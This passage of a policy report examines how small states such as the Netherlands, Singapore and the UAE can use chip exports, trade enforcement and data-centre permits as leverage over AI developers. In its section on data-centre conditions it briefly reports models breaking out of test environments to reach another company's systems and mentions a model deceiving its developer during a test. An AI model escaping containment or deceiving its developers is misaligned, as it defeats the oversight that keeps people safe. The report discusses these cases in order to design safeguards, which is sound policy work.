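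A broad condition on developers' conduct would therefore probably fail if it ever reached court. A government that wanted to change that conduct would have to negotiate politically, most likely with Washington rather than the developers, using licences as implicit leverage.

### How long a refusal takes to reach developers

Leicht's *The Awareness Gap* describes restricting ASML's exports as a "desperation move" for countries that AI has left behind and that want to slow it down. The restrictions would take time to have an effect, because there is a delay between delivering a machine and producing chips with it.

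If the Netherlands stopped licensing new EUV machines today, installed machines would keep running, and machines shipped last month would still enter production. Engineers first have to install and tune a new machine, and a wafer can then take up to six months to become finished chips, according to ASML. If installation and tuning take about another six months, a machine produces its first finished chips about a year after delivery, so chip output would keep growing for about a year. If builders need another three months to put the chips into servers and connect them, developers would first notice the halt after about fifteen months. They would keep their existing computing capacity but receive less new capacity than planned.

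The loss can be estimated roughly. Assume that a year of deliveries adds a fifth to EUV capacity and that the supply of AI chips shrinks in proportion. After a one-year refusal, supply would be 1/1.2, or 83%, of what it would otherwise have been. With new AI computing capacity doubling about every nine months, growth makes up the difference in

9 × log₂(1.2) ≈ 2.4 months

A refusal that lasted two years would delay developers by about 4.4 months. The actual delay could be shorter, because chip factories would give priority to AI companies, which pay more than phone makers. It could be longer if memory chips, which also need EUV machines, became the bottleneck.

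Refusing to service the machines would do more damage. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), an article on a Dutch technology news site, estimates that without ASML's maintenance, yields (the share of chips that work) at Chinese factories would decline within 12 to 18 months. The estimate is for DUV machines, and the article gives no source for it. EUV machines are more delicate and would probably deteriorate sooner. Customers would notice each breakdown only after a further delay, because wafers spend so long in production. The table compares the two refusals, with the same assumption of three months for servers.

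| Time after the decision | New EUV machines refused | Servicing and parts refused |
|---|---|---|
| First weeks | All installed machines keep running | Machines run on the parts in stock |
| Up to about 12 months | Output still grows as earlier deliveries start work | Repairs take longer and some machines stop |
| 12 to 18 months | Chip output stops growing as planned | Yields fall, if the estimate for DUV machines applies |
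| Effect on developers | From about month 15, less new capacity than planned | By month 21 to 27, possibly much earlier, fewer new chips than before |

Governments and companies would respond sooner than that. Chipmakers would stockpile parts at the first sign of restrictions. IO+ reports that the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have already stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion because they expected tighter rules. The Netherlands would also incur losses in the first quarter. Taiwan and South Korea together accounted for half of ASML's sales in 2025, or about €16.5 billion, and its largest customer paid €7.8 billion.

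This timing weakens the threat on both conditions for leverage, because the target loses almost nothing in the first year while the Netherlands starts losing immediately. A developer or government that expected the Dutch to give in within a year would have little reason to concede anything.

### What other countries can withhold from ASML

ASML depends on foreign suppliers almost as much as chipmakers depend on it. Suppliers around the world provide about 80% of the materials and components in its machines, by cost. Its American factories are in Wilton, Connecticut, and in San Diego, where the EUV light source comes from. If the United States stopped exports from San Diego, ASML could not complete a new EUV machine.

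Germany has similar leverage. ASML tells investors that if the German company Carl Zeiss SMT ended the relationship or could not produce for a long time, "we would effectively cease to be able to conduct our business". Trumpf, another German company, makes the laser that hits the tin droplets. The Dutch government would need at least the German government's tacit consent to use EUV machines for a political purpose.

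China can withhold rare earths, which ASML's machines need for their magnets. It restricted their export in 2025 and extended the rules to products that foreign companies make with Chinese material. It then suspended these controls until 10 November 2026 as part of a trade agreement with the United States. ASML began preparing for such restrictions in early 2024 and had seen no material effect on customers by the time of its annual report.

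The United States can also restrict shipments from other countries, mainly through two rules. Under the first, a foreign product needs an American licence if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, even when it ships from Veldhoven to Shanghai. Since 2023 that share has been zero for some DUV machines bound for advanced Chinese factories, so a single controlled part is enough to require a licence. The second, the foreign direct product rule, covers goods that companies make abroad with American technology or software, or in plants that rely on them. Both rules have an exception for countries with equivalent controls of their own, including the Netherlands.

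That exception is the most concrete thing the Dutch have gained by cooperating. In 2024 the Netherlands put two older DUV models under its own licensing rules, after the United States had restricted them. This returned the decision on whether those machines could go to China to the Dutch government, which could keep it as long as it mostly decided as the US government wished.

### The MATCH Act

A bill now before Congress, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, would remove much of that discretion. Members of both parties introduced it in April 2026. It would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking equipment in China, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). If an ally did not comply, the US Commerce Department would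 have to apply American controls to that ally's equipment.

The bill mainly concerns DUV machines, because ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. It would cover more DUV models than the Dutch rules do. It would also bar ASML from servicing machines that Chinese customers already own, as Quell (2026) reports in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. That is roughly all of ASML's business in China, which the company expects to provide about 20% of its sales this year.

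China's share was higher until recently, at 36.1% of net sales in 2024 and 29.1% in 2025. Tom's Hardware gives 33% for 2025, but it counts machines rather than revenue. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has estimated that a full servicing ban would reduce revenue by 14 to 15% and operating income by 16 to 17%, according to IO+. Servicing alone can hardly account for that much, because service and upgrades worldwide make up only a quarter of ASML's revenue, and more than half of that quarter would have to come from China. The estimate probably includes lost sales of machines that customers would no longer buy if nobody could maintain them. Dassen also argues that a ban would push Chinese companies to develop their own equipment faster.

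The Dutch government has opposed the bill. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington to lobby against it in June, the same month the Netherlands joined the Pax Silica alliance. In November the foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the bill could leave ASML unable to do business in China at all. Quell reports that the cabinet was working with Brussels and preparing in case the bill passed. It would prefer to keep judging exports case by case.

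Members of parliament have backed the cabinet. They wrote to Congress in early December, arguing that the restrictions could undermine the technological advantage the United States wants to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the plan "extremely unwise" while visiting President Emmanuel Macron in Paris, and is looking for support elsewhere in Europe. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation.

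Some critics call the bill inconsistent. It would stop the Dutch company ASML from repairing older equipment in China, while the United States still lets Nvidia sell certain advanced AI chips there. European politicians, including the Dutch member of the European Parliament Bart Groothuis, say this selective treatment damages trust in American leadership on technology. ASML could also face legal trouble in China, whose blocking rules can penalise companies for obeying foreign sanctions.

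Supporters of the MATCH Act want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress usually passes in December. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version of the defence bill. Support for tighter controls has grown since then because of reports about Nvidia and possible chip smuggling to China. But IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on 8 December that Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, considers the act too broad as written and says it may slip to next year if Congress cannot amend it in time. Sjoerdsma was due back in Washington that week. Gallego still expects enough political support to continue restricting China's access to advanced chip technology, so a delay would give the Dutch time to negotiate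 but would not end the dispute.

Congress's plan shows how little the Dutch licence protects Dutch control, since the United States can stop a sale without Dutch agreement. It would still prefer to have that agreement, because Dutch customs officers and ASML's compliance staff are better placed to enforce a rule than officials in Washington, and a quarrel with an ally has drawbacks. That preference is the Netherlands' main source of leverage in the dispute, and it provides much less leverage than ASML's monopoly suggests.

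### Nexperia and the speed of retaliation

The Dutch government learned how damaging Chinese retaliation can be after it intervened in Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen. Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips for cars and household appliances and is owned by the Chinese group Wingtech. On 30 September 2025 the economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that the government had never used before, to block decisions that might move Nexperia's technology and production out of Europe. In early October a court in Amsterdam suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who also founded Wingtech.

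In the same week, the US Commerce Department extended its trade restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed party, and Wingtech was on the list. Months earlier, American officials had told the Dutch that Zhang's position would count against an exemption for Nexperia.

China responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. Although the company makes most of its wafers in Europe, about 70% of its chips go through a factory in Dongguan for cutting and packaging. Within weeks, carmakers in Europe and Japan warned that a shortage of these chips, which cost a few cents each, would stop production lines, and Honda cut output in North America.

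The dispute eased mainly because of a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping at the end of October. The United States suspended its ownership rule for a year, until 10 November 2026, and China began to exempt Nexperia's chips for civilian use from the export ban. On 19 November Karremans suspended the Dutch order. Business still did not return to normal, because Nexperia's European management had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan and the two halves of the company kept disputing payment and control. In February 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered a formal investigation into the company's management and kept Zhang suspended.

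The Dutch government kept part of what it wanted, since Zhang did not return, but it gave up the order under pressure and was absent from the most important meeting. The case concerned the ownership of a company, not export licences, so it does not prove that China would react the same way to a refusal by ASML. China had complained about the 2023 DUV controls without doing comparable damage.

The episode does show that retaliation can do harm quickly and can reach a state through its allies. China's ban came four days after the Dutch order, whereas a refusal to license EUV machines would probably take more than a year to affect an AI developer. The ban also hurt German and Japanese carmakers more than anyone in the Netherlands, which gave the Dutch government's own partners a reason to want the dispute settled. Estimates of the harm from retaliation should therefore include allies' losses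 and the pressure those allies would apply as a result.

### What Dutch controls have achieved

The controls have done much to advance American policy towards China. China has no EUV machine from ASML, and its chipmakers have to use slower and more costly methods to make advanced processors. The United States could not have done this alone without applying its extraterritorial rules much more harshly. But the controls came late enough for Chinese companies to stockpile DUV machines, and they have encouraged a well-funded effort to build domestic equipment.

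The controls have had no comparable result for AI safety. No developer has tested a model, protected its weights or delayed a release because of a Dutch licence. The controls may have slowed Chinese developers, and some supporters argue that a longer American lead gives American companies time to be careful. That helps only if the companies use the time for safety, which no Dutch rule requires. Scarce chips have not given Chinese models reliable safeguards either, as the government tests of Kimi K3 showed.

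The Dutch do not appear to have asked Washington for safety concessions. Their public arguments over the MATCH Act concern sovereignty, trade and China's progress in making its own machines. Yet the dispute is a rare occasion when Congress and the White House want something that the Netherlands has some freedom to give. The Dutch government could offer to tighten particular DUV or servicing rules if Washington agreed to a modest safety request, such as sharing American test findings on new models' hacking abilities with the Dutch cyber security agency. Washington would give up little by agreeing, and the Netherlands would benefit directly.

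The offer would still carry risks. ASML would lose Chinese sales, China might retaliate, and Dutch voters might ask why their government had traded a successful company's business for test reports. The request would also compete with the cabinet's top priority, keeping its own say over exports. Dutch consent will be worth much less once a law obliges the Commerce Department to impose American controls after 150 days. If Congress postpones the bill to 2027, the Netherlands will have a few more months to bargain with its cooperation.

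## Policing the trade in AI chips

Singapore matters to the AI industry as a place where firms sign contracts, pay invoices and move goods between countries, though it makes none of the processors that train frontier models and has no company like ASML. Its government therefore has authority over the companies registered there, the statements they make to suppliers and the cargo that crosses its territory. American officials want help with all three because they suspect that restricted chips reach China through South-east Asia.

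### Why Nvidia's sales figures mislead

Nvidia attributed $23.68 billion of its revenue, about 18% of the total, to Singapore in the year to January 2025, according to Bullfincher's *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region*. Tham (2026), in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, gives 22%, probably for a single quarter of 2025, and adds that only 1% of the chips stay in the country. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026), Tan See Leng, then second minister for trade and industry, told parliament in February 2025 that goods delivered to Singapore made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue and went mainly to large companies and the government.

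The two figures differ because Nvidia used to sort its revenue by where it sent the bill. Many large customers handle their invoices through a Singapore office but have the hardware shipped straight to data centres elsewhere. Nvidia told investors in 2025 that US-based customers had placed more than 99% of the data-centre orders it billed to Singapore.

Nvidia's more recent accounts no longer show this trade, because during its 2026 fiscal year the company began sorting revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters. On that basis the United States accounted for $149.6 billion of roughly $216 billion in the year to January 2026, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). If a Californian company buys chips through its Singapore office for a data centre in Malaysia, the sale now counts as American.

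Neither method measures smuggling. When a small Singaporean company buys servers from Dell, Nvidia's customer is Dell, so the sale may never appear in Nvidia's figures for Singapore. The servers in Singapore's main criminal case came from Dell and two other server makers.

### The server fraud prosecution

American export rules bar server makers from supplying advanced chips to Chinese companies without a licence. The makers therefore ask each buyer who will use the equipment, but a buyer who intends to pass the servers on to a Chinese company has a reason to lie.

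Singapore has its own export control law for strategic goods, but it does not enforce controls that another country has imposed on its own, such as the American limits on AI chips. Its prosecutors have instead relied on section 424B of the Penal Code, which makes fraud by false representation an offence punishable by up to 20 years in prison, a fine or both. They must prove that the buyer dishonestly misled the supplier, but not that the export itself was illegal in Singapore.

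The investigation began with an anonymous tip about servers that had gone to Malaysia and perhaps further. In February 2025, prosecutors charged Alan Wei, Aaron Woon and Li Ming in a case that Malay Mail (2025) valued at US$390 million. By April 2026, the police were investigating 22 people and companies and had also charged Jenny Lim, the finance chief of Aperia International, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026).

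According to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026), Wei, Woon and Lim, who ran the Aperia group, allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. Li allegedly told Super Micro that another firm, Luxuriate Your Life, would keep its servers and lease them out. Prosecutors say both statements were false.

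The July 2026 charges added the four companies and extended the case to money laundering, which carries up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to S$500,000 per charge. Police seized about S$1 million in bank accounts and barred the sale of a house worth about S$55 million (US$43 million), which they allege Wei bought partly with S$38 million from the fraud. Wei and the Aperia companies are contesting every charge, and their lawyers want the authorities to consider how much the export rules were changing at the time (Alkhatib, 2026, *Nvidia chips case*).

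On 13 November 2026 prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, who held senior posts at two firms that allegedly bought 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions. Shi faces 41 charges of consenting to money laundering by those firms, according to CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026). Five people and six companies now face charges. The government summarised its enforcement record that week, 21 months after the first charges, and listed prosecutions but no convictions.

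### Megaspeed and the limits of one country's police

A second investigation has produced no charges. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-registered company that rents out computing power, of helping Chinese customers obtain restricted chips. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) reports that companies under investigation bought servers and sent them through Singapore to Malaysia, and that police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone somewhere else, contrary to the declarations.

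The information Singapore's police needed was in foreign records. They asked Super Micro, an American company, for information but received little. They raised the problem with American officials in July 2025, and since September 2025 they have repeated the request several times to the Department of Justice and the FBI, again with little result. In February 2026 they concluded that they had too little evidence to charge Megaspeed's former chief executive over the declarations. They warned her for knowingly providing inaccurate information and barred her from returning to Singapore. Six other people remain under investigation, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

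Without waiting for a trial, the US Commerce Department moved on 23 November 2026 to blacklist Megaspeed and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, Wong (2026) reports in *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. Sellers now need a licence to supply those companies with American technology and will probably not get one. Blacklisting requires far less proof than a conviction, but the owners can get around it by registering a new company, whereas a prison sentence would stop the people involved.

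### What a hub can choose to do

A hub could enforce only its own law, as Singapore has done. This costs honest traders almost nothing, and it gives China little to object to, since most countries punish fraud. But it catches only buyers who lie, and only when police can obtain the evidence. It also failed to satisfy the US government. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced that exporters would need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, citing the risk of diversion to China.

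The hub could instead write American controls into its own law, so that customs officers could stop a shipment that lacked a US licence. It would then have to keep up with rules that change often. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system in January 2025, and four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In January 2026 Washington also relaxed its policy on China and began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chip case by case instead of presuming a refusal, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). A hub that had copied the earlier policy would have been blocking sales that the US might now allow.

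Adopting the American rules could seriously damage Singapore's relations with China. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the November rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction". China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the United States. If Singapore wrote the same restrictions into its own statutes, China could treat them as Singaporean policy, and many Chinese technology companies have offices in Singapore that they could move. Adopting the rules also wouldn't guarantee better treatment from the United States. Malaysia introduced its own permit requirement for exports of American AI chips in July 2025 and was still on the November list.

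End-user checks are a middle course. Sellers can verify a buyer's owners and premises before delivery, and officials can visit afterwards to check that the equipment matches the paperwork. American officials visited Megaspeed for this purpose in June 2025, with the company's consent and the Singapore government's help. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong now offers to facilitate more visits and is negotiating a mechanism through which, in his words, "America can do its own enforcement". Singapore avoids enforcing foreign law itself but lets foreign officials do so on its soil, and Beijing may see little difference. Traders face extra paperwork and delays, and have to show their customers' details to another government.

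The checks also miss a large part of the problem, because an inspector can count the servers in a building without learning who is using them over the internet. "Knowing where a chip is installed answers only half the question," said Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, according to Garekar (2026), in *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*. The November rule therefore also requires a licence for chips when the exporter knows they will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. To apply the rule, a data centre has to find out who ultimately owns each large customer. A hub could make that check a legal duty for every operator on its territory.

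The hub could also require chips that report their location. The chip answers a coded message from a server whose position is known, using a secret key that no other chip has. Because no signal travels faster than light, the time the answer takes sets an upper limit on the distance:

*d* ≤ *c* × *t* / 2

Here *d* is the distance to the chip, *c* is the speed of light (about 300,000 kilometres a second) and *t* is the time for the round trip. If a server in Singapore gets an answer within 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur, but not in southern China, some 2,600 kilometres away. A slow answer is harder to interpret, because a congested network can delay the answer from a chip that has not moved.

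Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software of this kind, which customers could choose to install. A single small state could hardly force Nvidia to build it into every chip, but it could refuse to let data centres run chips without it. The feature itself would be a small burden on honest operators, though some customers would worry about what else the chip might report. Damage to relations with China could be a bigger problem. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained tracking or remote shutdown functions, and a state that required such functions would probably lose Chinese business.

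All four policies share the weakness that a company can move its invoicing to another city within weeks, and smugglers can register elsewhere even faster. This makes *T* in the first condition for leverage very short, so Singapore could gain little by threatening to close its trade to Nvidia. The prime minister has said that Singapore can manage the new rule's effect on goods passing through. He is more concerned about the chips that companies and data centres use in Singapore. Washington therefore has the stronger threat, because it can refuse licences for those chips.

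### The effect on AI safety

Enforcement changes which developers get computing power but has little effect on the world's total, because a supplier that refuses a suspicious buyer can sell the same server to someone else. The amounts in the court cases are also small. The US$390 million in the original fraud case is about 0.3% of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025. No court has established where those servers went.

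Whether the shift helps depends on who loses the chips and who gains them. Moving computing power from Chinese developers to the American companies that signed the September accord could reduce risk a little, provided the signatories keep their promises. It could also increase risk if they use the extra chips to train more dangerous models sooner. In either case, customs checks in Singapore don't make developers test their models more carefully.

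A hub's records of owners, locations and large cloud customers could later supply part of the information that governments would need to verify a halt like the one Barnett describes. China would be more likely to accept that information from a state that had kept the same records on American companies as on others. The November rule, however, exempts companies headquartered in the United States from the country-based licence requirement, provided the exporter reports the sale.

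### What Singapore has received

Singapore's cooperation has so far earned it mostly praise. On 1 December, Helberg said that Washington wanted the country to "shape the standard for trusted AI data centres" and that trustworthy entities would keep their access to American technology. The two governments have also agreed to follow up on arrangements for that access, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026). Both promises concern chips that Singaporean companies could buy without a licence until mid-November. In late November, Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong could not confirm whether Nvidia had halted server shipments to the country, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026).

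Information sharing has been just as uneven. When asked whether the United States had helped enough with the Megaspeed investigation, the prime minister said that Singapore had requested information and "not all of it was forthcoming".

Neither government has announced any concession on AI safety, and Singapore does not appear to have asked for one. Its best opportunity to ask is the inspection mechanism, which the two governments are still negotiating and Washington cannot run without Singapore's consent. In return for its consent, Singapore could request prompt answers to its police requests and American test findings on models that its companies use. It would have to ask before the mechanism is in place, because withdrawing cooperation afterwards would put its chip licences at risk.

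## Setting conditions for data centres

A data centre puts part of an AI developer's operation under another country's law. The host state has the servers on its own soil and supplies their electricity, whereas the Netherlands can influence OpenAI only through a chain of chipmakers and cloud companies. A host state could make permission to build depend on safety conditions. The UAE has the largest such project of any small wealthy state, but the United States set almost all the conditions on it.

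### What a host state controls

A developer that wants a gigawatt of power, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, needs a site, a grid connection and often new power stations. The host government can grant, delay or refuse each of these. It also issues building permits and engineers' visas, sets taxes and clears the servers through customs. Once the data centre is running, inspectors can enter it, and courts can order the operator to hand over records or stop work.

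A host state can control a data centre more easily than the model running in it. A developer can encrypt the weights it stores on a server in Abu Dhabi and keep the keys in California. Police who seized the machines might find only unreadable files, and the developer would still have its own copy of the weights.

The host has even less control over the chips, because they need American permission and the operator will want to replace them every few years. An American company also stays subject to American law wherever its servers are. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, US authorities can demand data that American companies store abroad. The June 2026 order against Anthropic covered foreign users everywhere, so hosting the servers would not have kept those models running.

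In oil and mining, a host country can demand more once a company has sunk its money there, because the company can no longer freely choose among countries. Economists call this an obsolescing bargain. The effect is weaker for data centres because AI hardware ages quickly, and the host needs both the company and Washington again to get the next generation of chips. Imposing new terms late can also expose the state to compensation claims under its contracts or an investment treaty.

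Chatham House advises states that side with a great power to use their energy and location as leverage when they align with it, and to write down both the access they are promised and the grounds for suspending it. A safety condition would belong in the same documents. The landlord, the cloud company and the developer are often separate firms, so each contract would have to pass the condition on to the next firm.

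### Training sites and serving sites

A training site runs one job on thousands of closely connected chips for weeks or months. A serving site handles millions of separate requests from users of a finished model. An operator can switch the same chips between the two uses, so a permit that covers only serving needs to define the term and provide some way of checking that the operator complies.

Interrupting a training run delays the next model, though the developer saves its progress regularly and can resume elsewhere if it has enough free chips. Interrupting a site that runs models for customers affects them immediately, unless the developer can send their requests to another site. Conditions on training concern what a model might become able to do and who might steal it, while the risks at a serving site come mainly from users.

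The Abu Dhabi campus seems meant mostly for serving models to users. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) presents it as a regional platform within 3,200 kilometres of nearly half the world's population. This location gives the UAE little leverage over a developer, because serving users from farther away adds little delay. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip takes 32 milliseconds from 3,200 kilometres away and 110 milliseconds from 11,000 kilometres away, roughly the distance from Abu Dhabi to Virginia. Few people would notice the difference in a chatbot that takes several seconds to write its answer. The UAE's value as a host depends more on money, electricity and speed of construction.

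### Conditions a host could set

A register of large computing jobs would tell the host when someone was training a frontier model on its territory. The operator would report any job above a threshold, such as California's 10²⁶ operations, along with the customer's name and the planned dates. To see which sites the register should cover, assume that each chip needs 2 kilowatts and performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. A 200-megawatt site then holds about 100,000 chips and reaches the threshold in

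10²⁶ / (10⁵ × 10¹⁵) = 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days

A 10-megawatt site with 5,000 chips would need more than seven months to reach the threshold, so the register could leave out most ordinary data centres. The register would have to count the whole run, including any part done abroad, or a developer could split it between two countries and stay below the threshold in each.

The host's technology regulator could compare the reports with electricity meter readings and chip deliveries, which show how much computing was possible but not what it was for. No host state appears to have such a register. The United States came close with an executive order of October 2023 that made developers report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

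Customer identity checks would require the operator to find out who rents its chips and who owns the renting company, and a regulator would audit its files. The United States has already imposed such checks to keep out Chinese companies. A host state concerned with safety would also want to identify criminals and unknown laboratories. The checks work for companies that rent servers directly. But if OpenAI rents a whole building, the operator has only one respectable customer to check, and only OpenAI knows who its users are.

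Security standards would cover guards, staff vetting, network defences and the protection of model weights. An outside auditor could certify compliance, and the host state's cyber security agency could check samples. American chip licences already impose such standards in the Gulf, and Norway requires data-centre operators in general to keep their facilities adequately secure.

The host would learn from incident reports when weights had been stolen or a model had broken out of its test environment. OpenAI's models reached another company's systems in July 2026, and Woodward and Rogoyski cite a BBC report that Meta disclosed a similar case in August. They argue that much of the near-term danger comes from poor containment, and that regulators concentrating on the terms of release give it too little attention. A host could require developers to disconnect any servers used for hacking tests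 from outside networks, and to report every time that isolation fails. A regulator would struggle to detect unreported incidents, so it would depend on whistleblowers and on comparing the reports it receives with those filed in California. EU law requires data-centre providers to give early warning of serious cyber incidents within 24 hours, but it is written for outages and break-ins and would not normally cover a model that deceives its developer during a test.

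Inspection helps enforce the other conditions. Inspectors can count chips, trace cables and read access logs, but they can't tell what a model can do by looking at the servers. The developer and the US government will also worry that the inspectors are spies. They would find it easier to accept an independent firm that both governments trusted than Emirati or Singaporean officials. At present, American officials do some of this work abroad, including a US Commerce Department export control officer stationed in the UAE.

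A tested shutdown procedure would settle in advance who can order a site to stop, how the operator confirms that the order is real, and what happens next. The operator would probably cut outside connections first, then end the running jobs, then switch off the chips while keeping the cooling on. A yearly drill would show how long this takes and which hospitals or government offices depend on the site. The host state could send observers and measure the drop in power. A 2025 Texas law requires large new electricity users, including data centres, to be able to reduce or disconnect their load in a grid emergency. No state seems to have required such a procedure because of dangers from the model itself. A shutdown would stop the model only at that site, and the developer could keep serving it from elsewhere.

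The register and the incident reports would cost developers least, since they mainly pass on information that the operator or developer already has.

### The Abu Dhabi campus

Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the president of the UAE, and Donald Trump unveiled the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The plan was for 5 gigawatts of data centres on 10 square miles (26 square kilometres), powered by nuclear, solar and gas plants. At full size, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

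The Emirati AI company G42 leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the president's brother and national security adviser, controls G42, so the state and the landlord are hard to tell apart. That should make it easier to set conditions, since the same person could put them in a permit or a lease.

The first phase is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said it will have enough capacity to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models (Reuters, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026).

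Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* on 8 December 2026 that construction of the first two buildings, which will supply 200 megawatts, was complete. According to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*, the facility was then entering commissioning, when engineers test the equipment before customers use it. The campus therefore has 4% of its planned capacity built and probably none of it in regular service.

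### Who set the conditions

The US government attached conditions to computing power in the Gulf before the campus existed. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* says the Biden administration assumed foreign governments would accept such procedures to get superior American technology. In October 2024 the Commerce Department opened a scheme that let approved foreign data centres receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the host country had to assure the US government that the technology would be safe and secure. The host was therefore accepting terms from the supplier's government rather than setting them for a developer.

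The agreement of May 2025 followed the same pattern. In return for Nvidia chips and other American technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China, invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States, and take strict measures against diversion. The two governments also agreed to strengthen customer identity checks, and they reserved the computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. The UAE therefore could not let a Chinese company rent part of the campus without breaking a promise to Washington.

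Even after that, chips arrived slowly, and the UAE's land and electricity could not shorten the wait. Microsoft obtained licences under the Biden administration that let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the UAE, and it credited this largely to its work on meeting cybersecurity and national security conditions. In September 2025 it won approval for the equivalent of 60,400 more, under updated safeguards. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the company had been close to running out of computing capacity in the UAE, according to Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access*.

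G42 got its own approval two months later, when the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed it to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Pietsch (2025) reported in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* that the department's export bureau would monitor compliance. On the assumptions used above, those chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 33 days. A register at that threshold would therefore have been relevant from G42's first large delivery, but neither government announced one.

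A July 2026 rule replaced most of the individual licences with a list. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets Emirati government agencies, G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American companies receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence. The eight include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and xAI, but not Anthropic. Other companies can apply to join the list, and state-owned companies are not included automatically.

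The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027, and by then they must either have become American companies or apply again. Becoming American would put G42, the UAE's main instrument for setting conditions on the campus, more directly under American law than it is now. Otherwise, G42 will have to ask Washington for a renewal while the campus is half built.

The rule was still a considerable gain for the UAE. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the UAE is now the only country in its export group that belongs to none of the multilateral export control regimes. Israel and Saudi Arabia are not in that export group. The Commerce Department justified the change by citing the UAE's help in the war against Iran, its trade with the United States and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment there. These assets won the concession,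 and a data-centre site was at most a small part of them.

Critics of the rule mostly worry about China and corruption. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the royal behind G42 had secretly bought 49% of a cryptocurrency company linked to Trump. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that the new arrangement ends debate inside the administration over licences for companies like G42. That debate also gave people in Washington a chance to ask for better safeguards.

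Listed companies still have to obey restrictions on how they use the chips. Washington added the November limit on serving Chinese companies to a part of the export regulations that the July rule leaves in place, so the limit also covers Abu Dhabi. According to Morrison Foerster, the limit counts data centres that share work over a network as one site, and it applies if an operator changes customers after the chips arrive. Operators that already provide a lot of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

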